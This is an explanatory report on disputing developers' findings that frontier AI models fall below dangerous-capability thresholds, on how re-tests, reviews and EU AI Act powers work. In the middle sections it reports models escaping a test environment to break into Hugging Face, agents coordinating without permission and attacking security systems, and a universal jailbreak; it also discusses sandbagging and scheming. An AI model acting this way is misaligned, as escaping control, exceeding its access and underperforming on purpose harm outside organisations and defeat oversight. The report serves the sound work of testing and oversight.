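# Independent re-testing of an AI model when a finding that it is below a danger threshold is disputed

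## What a below-threshold finding says, and why it is open to dispute

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, test them for dangerous capabilities before release. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a well-defended computer system, or speed up AI research beyond what people can supervise. For each danger, a developer or a government can set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stricter safeguards or limits apply. A below-threshold finding is a conclusion that a model has not reached a given threshold. Usually the developer makes that finding about its own model.

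When someone disputes a below-threshold finding, one remedy is a re-test, in which a different body from the one that made the finding evaluates the same model again for dangerous capabilities. That body might be the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) or CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Whether a re-test can help depends on what the original finding claimed and which part of the claim is disputed.

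### What a threshold is and what it triggers

A threshold describes an ability in words, not as a test score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can produce zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can give enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Careful people could disagree about what "many", "hardened" or "severe" means before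 anyone runs a test.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still judged GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, against the existing thresholds.

The precautions a developer takes depend on whether its model reaches a danger threshold. If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company requires safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate ones. For a model below High, the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, may recommend no further action. Google considers the risk of developing and deploying a model acceptable if the model reaches none of Google's thresholds.

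On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By September 1, it had firmer evidence and had concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the consequences: several weeks of delay to parts of the model's development and release, stronger safeguards, and advanced cyber work open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the same model below Critical in biology, where the company kept its existing High safeguards. The developer that would face the consequences of a Critical finding also decides whether to make it, so outsiders have good reason to want to examine how it decides.

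### How a developer reaches a finding

The biology finding makes a good worked example, because OpenAI published most of the steps.

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI system, what harm they might do, and where they would get stuck without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the actor matters as much as the AI model, because advice that helps a team with a laboratory a good deal does little for a novice without one. At OpenAI's Critical level, the actor is either an expert trying to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat or the AI model itself, completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI supposes that the hard parts include coming up with creative ideas and designing novel pathogens.

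Testers can't responsibly test that by asking a model to design a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that they believe require the same ability. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that such proxies need careful validation with domain experts. OpenAI ran four proxy tasks on Astra, three of them new and built on unpublished laboratory data. For each task, it set an indicative threshold, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the actual danger threshold.

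| Proxy task | Indicative threshold | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a gene-carrying virus shell will package properly | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Predict how single mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rank how well bat coronavirus proteins get into cells through different mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Predict mutations as a bacterial virus and a plasmid evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

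A model attempts tasks like these through a harness, the software that lets it act by supplying prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. For the virus-shell task, Astra had a Python environment and web search. Testers also choose a token budget, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write before the test stops it. These choices are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance, which may include training it further for the task. Because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of Astra, one without that training.

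The finding also depends on judgement, more than the precise scores suggest. OpenAI concedes that setting the indicative thresholds for the three new tasks was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with any other evidence it has and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

The judgement can favour caution. Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four biology tests for the lower level, High, and OpenAI treated the model as High even though it suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative. Astra passed one of the three, a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score from 63.33% to 90%.

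Some findings involve less work than this. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. Testers can simulate a large part of an attack from end to end. They can test for particular bottleneck skills, as OpenAI did here. Or they can show that a new model is weaker on general benchmarks than one they have already cleared. The last approach takes little work, but if the older model was wrongly cleared, every later clearance based on it rests on the same mistake.

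### Why a failure proves less than a success

A genuine success on a task shows that a model can do that task, although success on a proxy proves ability only at the proxy. If the model fails, we learn only that it did not do the task with the prompts, harness and budget used. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude from this difference that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one.

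In a cyber test of Astra, OpenAI set the model to attack a hardened browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents and no expert hints. Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some production protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Testers who had stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Irregular, an outside security firm that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on any fully hardened target. The two sets of tests used different targets and conditions, so their results do not strictly conflict. They should not be averaged either, because one real success against a hardened target shows that the ability exists, however many other attempts fail.

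A below-threshold finding therefore needs more than low scores. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. To cause the harm in the threat model, an attacker would need the model to supply a certain ability.
2. A model that could supply that ability would reach the indicative score on the proxy tasks.
3. In the test, the model scored below the indicative score.
4. The testers got at least as much out of the model as a real attacker could.
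5. Therefore no attacker can get that ability from the model, and it is below the threshold.

The argument is valid, but all four premises can be disputed. The third is mostly a matter of record. Challengers do dispute the first two, which rest on expert opinion about how harm happens and what a proxy measures, but they usually dispute the fourth. Without it, the other three could all be true of a dangerous model that nobody tested hard enough. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got a model to do and what a capable user could get it to do, and measurements have sometimes found it to be very large.

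Developers hardly defend the strong form of premise 4. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and techniques keep improving after the test. Google accepts that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, and argues for conservative evaluations for that reason. The AI Security Institute, before it took its present name in February 2025, judged that its own methods were far from the ceiling a well-motivated actor could reach.

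The order of testing makes the problem worse. In the institute's early scheme, quick automated tests came first, and worrying or surprising results triggered slower, more thorough ones. OpenAI's procedure is similar: if the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the advisory group may stop there, although it can ask for a deeper study. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but it means that testers tend to stop elicitation after a low score and do more after a high one. Below-threshold findings will therefore often rest on the least effort, and these are the findings for which premise 4 most needs support.

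Premise 4 can also fail despite ample effort if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The model may choose to do this, or its developer may build the behavior in. Better tools do not help much against sandbagging.

The premise still has some support. Barnett and Thiergart allow that testers may have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions without safety training and permission to train the model for the dangerous task. An attacker who has only the public product must first get past its refusals and monitoring. The testers' advantage is probably enough against amateurs, but it may not be against a state with specialist staff, and much of it disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Google adds an exception for AI research, where it does not expect any outside group to try significantly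 harder than Google itself, so it counts its own experience of using the model as evidence. The premise has to be stronger where the worry is a model acting on its own, because testers must then match what the model could do for itself, which may be more than any human could draw out of it.

How much a failure counts as evidence therefore depends on how the test was set up. In the biology tests, the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra scored close together on the three new tasks (0.40 and 0.35, 0.42 and 0.45, and 13.13 and 12.58), so refusals probably do not explain the low results. The comparison does not show what longer runs, a different harness or further training would have added, and OpenAI acknowledges that any of these could bring out more capability than it saw.

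### Three kinds of second test

People who call for "another test" may have quite different things in mind, and each bears on a different premise.

A repetition runs the same tasks with the same set-up to check premise 3. Developers do sometimes make mistakes in running tests. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark and not a danger test, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, a repetition also gives some idea of how much luck affected the score.

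A stronger-elicitation test keeps the same tasks but tries to get better performance from the model, using a better harness, a larger token budget or further training. It directly tests premise 4. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one set of software flaws in the original evaluation. When another project gave the unchanged model a new harness, it exploited 71% at the first attempt.

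When someone doubts premise 2, a new-task test keeps the threshold but replaces the tasks. OpenAI did this with its own biology tests, retiring two of its three older Critical tests. One of them graded the model's DNA designs against another program's predictions instead of laboratory results, so a good score might have meant only that the model was copying the program's errors. New tasks can also guard against inflated scores. After Astra scored 100% on a public set of known browser-engine flaws, some of which it may have seen in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

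A re-tester may change the tasks and the harness together, often for good reason. A high score would still count against the finding, but it would not show whether the original testers chose poor proxies or did not try hard enough.

A familiar example of a second test is the B sample in sport, which repeats the first test. An athlete's urine is split between two bottles, A and B, which are sealed at collection. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can ask it to test B for the same substance. If B is clean, the A bottle may have been contaminated or its analysis faulty, and the charge is dropped. But repeating the test cannot reveal a drug that the method is unable to detect, because both bottles hold the same urine and go through the same kind of analysis.

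In doping control, testing the B sample protects an athlete who disputes a positive result. Someone who disputes a below-threshold finding is disputing a negative result, usually because they suspect that the method was too weak to detect what was there. Even an independent tester who repeats a weak method will most likely get the same negative result. Similarly, a doping laboratory has to change its analysis to detect a drug that it missed.

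## Deciding whether a re-test can settle the dispute

Anyone who wants a re-test should first read the developer's report closely to find out which version of the model the developer tested, whether that version still refused dangerous requests, what harness and token budget it had, and how many attempts it got at each task. An outside expert can often tell from these details whether the set-up was weak. If the report omits them, it is hard to improve on the developer's method, and a second tester may get a different score and be unable to explain the difference.

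The challenger also needs to know what result would have changed the developer's mind. Suppose a developer concludes that a model scoring 45% is below a threshold, but has never stated what 60% would have meant. If a re-tester then gets 60%, the developer can reply that its overall view of the evidence still stands, and nobody can show that it has broken its own rule.

### What developers disclose

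McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that covers both points for chemical and biological benchmarks. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, describe its elicitation techniques in detail, and report how many times it ran each test and what happened under other conditions. It should also state what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion, and disclose any notable disagreement over how to interpret the results. If some details could help an attacker, the developer can leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

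The standard applies only to reporting. A developer could describe a useless test in perfect detail and get full marks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report gave full details of elicitation or concrete falsification conditions. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic had published a threshold for each benchmark, but readers still could not tell which combination of results would have led to a higher risk level.

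This is a small study of one field, and all three of its authors had helped write the standard. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so other developers were probably disclosing less. Reporting has since improved, at least in places. For example, OpenAI's published thresholds for Astra's biology tests give a challenger a definite target.

### What the two sides disagree about

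Sometimes the disagreement really is about a measurement, and new data can settle it. Reed and colleagues give a good example. OpenAI tested o3 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions in a format where the model had to pick one correct answer from a list. The new model scored 59%, exactly the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in a harder format, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. (OpenAI had not ignored any advice here, since SecureBio published its recommended format after the o3 report came out.)

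When the dispute is over what a threshold means, two people can accept every score in a report and still disagree because they read "many" or "hardened" differently. More testing helps only if the model does so well, or so badly, that both readings give the same answer. Otherwise, someone with the authority to interpret the text has to decide what it means.

Critics may instead reject the threat model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that the company found in every severe cyber incident it analysed: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI had placed an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below its High level because that model was not consistent enough. A critic might object that attackers with AI will do harm in ways that past attackers could not, perhaps by making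 thousands of unreliable attempts. Repeating the consistency test would not answer that objection, but evidence about attacks might, as might an experiment on how much the model helps people carry them out.

If both sides accept that a model is dangerous and are arguing about its safeguards, they need to test the safeguards. The AI Security Institute did this for GPT-5.3-Codex. In about ten hours of manual work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. The jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each. That is a serious result about how easily someone can reach the model's abilities, but it doesn't measure how large those abilities are.

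Finally, a developer may have relied on judgement because it had no proper test. New data could help a great deal because so little exists, but the second body would be running the first proper test. It would have to build the tasks and set a passing score, ideally with both sides agreeing to them before anyone sees a result. If the tester chooses the passing score afterwards, the losing side will dispute the score.

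### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, was partly about wording and partly about the model's ability. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's indicative thresholds on all three of its cyber benchmarks, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for the High level. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

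OpenAI's framework ties the High cyber level to safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when the company uses a model heavily in its own work. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this fell short of what such safeguards would need. It argued that the safeguards were not required, because they apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over extended periods), and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy.

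The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the California law that holds large developers to their own published safety frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, had read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

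Testers could investigate whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but they could not test whether the published framework made the safeguards conditional on autonomy, which is a matter of interpretation. OpenAI had left much about the model's autonomy untested. It admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this ability and was relying on proxies, and it named one, TerminalBench. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion.

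The other evidence in the system card is mixed. CAISI found that the model kept making meaningful progress on hard cyber tasks after 50 million or more tokens and tens of hours of analysis. The model also completed 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, which OpenAI thought suggested better long-horizon autonomy. But Irregular, the outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. In Irregular's other tests, the model often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, against instructions, and the testers had to make it resume.

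A re-tester would have to decide how to treat those restarts. They may be a harness problem with an easy fix if a simple program can tell the model to carry on, but a model that needs a person to notice it is stuck is not working independently. All of this evidence comes from cyber tasks, while OpenAI's stated worry was that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage the company's research. Both sides would need to agree on the kind of work, its length and a success rate before a score could help settle the dispute.

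Even with an agreed test, the value of a re-test would have depended on the result:

| Reading of the framework | Re-test finds long-range autonomy | Re-test does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's: autonomy must also be present | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| The critics': High cyber ability is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

After a positive result, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards on either reading, so the argument about wording would no longer have affected what it should do next. A negative result would not have resolved that argument. Neither result would have settled the legal complaint, because the Attorney General would still have had to decide how the law treats a company that failed to detect an ability before release.

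### The July 2026 break-in and the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their cyber abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026) that several safety experts thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Meeting it would have triggered the company's pledge to halt further development. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, believed that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. He also saw how OpenAI might disagree, because one part of the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the July exploits may not have included the most severe kinds.

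OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the Critical level and promised a technical report. It came closest to a reply on August 7, when it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. Sol had taken part in the incident, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, identifies the main driver as another model, which the company kept for internal research and described as comparable in scale to Sol. The post does not give that model's threshold level. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra, which had no part in the break-in, the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had evidently not designated the research model as Critical.

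The models had already succeeded against a real company with real defences, and failing a re-test would not change that. Much of the disagreement is about whether the targets were "hardened" and which severity levels count. Experts could examine both questions using the incident records, without running the models again.

A new test would be more useful for finding out how much the ability depends on the conditions in July. The models were working under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used extremely high reasoning effort. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that by working together, the agents reached milestones that none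 could have reached alone.

The definition of Critical refers to what "the model" can do, which might mean one copy working alone or hundreds working together. A re-tester who ran each agent separately could therefore record a much lower level of ability without contradicting the incident. A useful re-test would vary the number of agents and the amount of compute, and try other well-defended targets, to see how reliably the model could repeat its success and what resources it would need. OpenAI has quarantined the research model's weights, so any outside tester would need the company to make the model available again.

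OpenAI built new tests from the incident, but they mostly measured what models were inclined to do. One test gave models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. In related tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's ordinary harness and system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) could cut this behaviour more than a hundredfold. These results matter for safety, but they don't lower estimates of what the models can do, since Astra reached Critical without making any such attempts.

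METR instead investigated the incident itself. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could therefore ask why the agents had joined the attack, which cannot be learned from a capability score. But they examined behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and did not set out to judge whether the research model was Critical.

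The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR was to state whether anything important had been removed without acknowledgement. METR reported no omissions beyond those noted in the text. It also said that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

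According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. For the July dispute, such an investigation was probably a better first step than a re-test, because the critics had already seen what the models could do and needed to know how they had done it and under what conditions.

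### Alternatives to a re-test

A challenger can ask an outside assessor to confirm the developer's existing work, which is less work than running a new set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that outside assessors can serve: confirming a developer's work, checking its robustness with different methods, and supplementing its staff with extra expertise. A re-test with better elicitation or new tasks is a robustness assessment. Supplementation helps a developer design better tests but isn't meant to check the developer's conclusions, so it does little for someone who distrusts them.

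Confirmation may involve rerunning the developer's tests, which the Forum thinks is particularly helpful when a model has fallen narrowly below a threshold. A rerun can expose coding errors, biased scoring or a result that depends on one lucky phrasing of the prompt. It requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact original procedure, which the Forum concedes are often difficult to get.

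Experts can also confirm a finding largely on paper. In a methodology review, they examine whether a test measures the ability it should, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This needs much less access to the model, but it will not catch errors that appear only when the tests run. In a holistic review, experts follow the whole argument from the scores to the decision. One common flaw the Forum lists is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which is the obvious danger in a below-threshold finding. The conclusions of such a review depend heavily on who carries it out. The Forum, which represents developers, assumes throughout that the developer chooses when to invite an assessor and how deeply the assessor can look.

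In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tried a review of this kind from outside the company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests on proxy tasks indicated Gemini did not have both.

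The reviewers found problems in the first step without running the model. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, most of it within 45 minutes. Nobody in either case was hiding anything. DeepMind could fairly reply that these were accidents, and that workplace reviewers might be better at spotting sabotage than mistakes. The two cases still contradict the assumption as DeepMind wrote it, and re-testing Gemini's stealth would not change that.

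The reviewers also could not tell what DeepMind meant by "severe harm", or whether "internal deployment" covered a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether the safety case played any part in the decision to release the model.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Barrett and colleagues consider METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports the closest comparison, and say one difference is that their own contact with the developer was limited. More contact would presumably have cleared up some of the missing definitions but made the review somewhat less independent of the company. Reading alone cannot show whether better elicitation would have raised Gemini's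 scores, so if that is the objection, settling it requires running the model.

The remaining alternative is to treat the model as above the threshold until someone shows that it is not. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February and with Astra in August. The great advantage is that stricter safeguards can begin at once while testers continue to collect evidence, as they did with Astra for more than three weeks before OpenAI reached a firm finding. This approach also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is best able to reduce it.

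Precaution can cause considerable delay and expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. The delay was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, not only a precaution about Astra. Because OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it also began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

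Safeguards can also burden users. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tuned its cyber monitor to miss as little as possible. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about a quarter of the responses it flagged belonged to the restricted categories. Many people who trigger such systems are doing legitimate security work, and some are trying to fix flaws that attackers would use.

Treating a model as High out of caution does not always end the dispute, either. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began after OpenAI had agreed to treat the model as High, because the two sides disagreed about which safeguards that required. A developer can also treat a model as High with little added burden if it reads the resulting obligations narrowly enough.

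## Who can order a re-test

Anyone who disputes a finding needs an authority that can make the developer provide the model for a re-test. Of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU has a law that lets officials demand access to a frontier model and test it even if the developer objects. The American and British governments test models by agreement with the developer. A university, a campaign group or a foreign government can ask any of the three for a test, but none has to run one.

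### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. If a model carries "systemic risk", which roughly means it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, its provider must also evaluate it for such risks and reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, get access to models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

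Before August, the Commission depended on developers to offer access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI did so while Anthropic was still under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said that once the AI Office had its powers, it would ensure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

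A challenger using the Act has to argue either that the provider failed to evaluate the model properly or that the model poses a systemic risk, because the Act does not make a company's own capability threshold the legal test. Four articles of the Act are relevant to these arguments.

| Article of the AI Act | Who can use it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 89: complaint | Anyone who has built an AI system on the model | The Commission examines the complaint |
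| 90: qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | The AI Office decides whether to act |
| 91: information request | The Commission, sometimes at the panel's request | The provider has to supply documents and answers |
| 92: evaluation | The AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | The Office or its appointed experts test the model |

#### Complaints and alerts

The Act calls those who build AI systems on a general-purpose model "downstream providers". Under Article 89, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, their complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and why they think the model's provider broke them. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the Commission does not accept anonymous complaints but handles complaints in confidence. It promises to examine them, but does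 not promise to test the model.

Downstream providers are an odd choice to monitor dangerous capabilities, because they depend on the developer for their own product and are more likely to know whether a model handles invoices reliably than whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Researchers and campaign groups may know more about the danger, but they have no equivalent right. Any person or organisation can use the Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool*, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers.

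The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a whistleblower tool that people who work with model providers can use anonymously. This could be the most useful reporting channel for a disputed below-threshold finding, because an employee may know that the testers stopped early or left out a high score. But a whistleblower cannot require the AI Office to run a test either.

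An outside expert may do better to approach the scientific panel, a group of independent specialists who advise the AI Office. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must give facts and reasons. It may also include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, so members could presumably submit results from their own tests of a public version.

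The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The regulation provides no way for the panel to appeal if the Office closes the alert.

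Outsiders cannot vote on an alert, but they may be able to present evidence. The chair may have the secretariat arrange a hearing with stakeholders if at least three panel members ask for one. A group with good evidence about a model would therefore need to convince three experts to get a hearing and 31 to get an alert.

#### Information requests and evaluations

If a developer's report has too little detail to judge, a sensible first step is to demand documents. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up and any other information it needs to check compliance. For a disputed finding, this could include the token budget, the number of attempts and the results that the developer left out of its public report. The panel can ask the Commission to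 make such a request if a third of the panel's members agree, but the AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

The Commission has used this power. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties to evaluate and reduce risk.

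The Office later sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, says the Office acted because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

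*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two purposes. The Office may check whether a provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate a model's systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The second purpose suits a disputed below-threshold finding better, because the Office does not first have to find the Article 91 information insufficient. The words "in particular" also suggest that it need not wait for an alert.

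The Office can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine. Before demanding access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This might clear up a misunderstanding with little effort, but the provider also learns in advance what the testers are worried about.

#### Interim measures and reopened cases

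A developer may release the disputed model before a re-test is finished. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, addresses this problem as well as the access and independence that an evaluation requires. Article 5 lets the European Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. There must also be a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the law.

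The infringement condition could be hard to meet in a dispute over capability, because the best evidence that a provider evaluated its model badly may be a second test that finds much more capability, and the Commission would want the interim measure before that test is finished. It would probably have to rely on documents. If they showed that the provider had given a model one short attempt at each task and never tested a helpful-only version, the Commission might find an apparent breach without running the model. It would find it much harder to act if the provider's evaluation had been careful but missed something.

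Under Article 6 of the regulation, the Commission can close proceedings by decision and later reopen them, for example if the decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. Suppose the Commission closes a case after a developer reports low scores, and a year later an outside laboratory gets high scores from the same model. If the laboratory used methods that the developer could have used, the developer's information was arguably incomplete. If it used a harness that did not exist at the time, the risks have arguably changed even though the model has not. The regulation gives these grounds as examples, so the Commission may not need to decide which one applies.

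A downstream provider whose complaint started the proceedings has the right to give its views before the Commission closes them. The regulation gives no such right to the scientific panel or to a campaign group whose evidence persuaded the Commission to investigate.

#### Whether the Commission has ordered an evaluation

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can order a new test without first opening formal proceedings, and such proceedings would not necessarily involve one.

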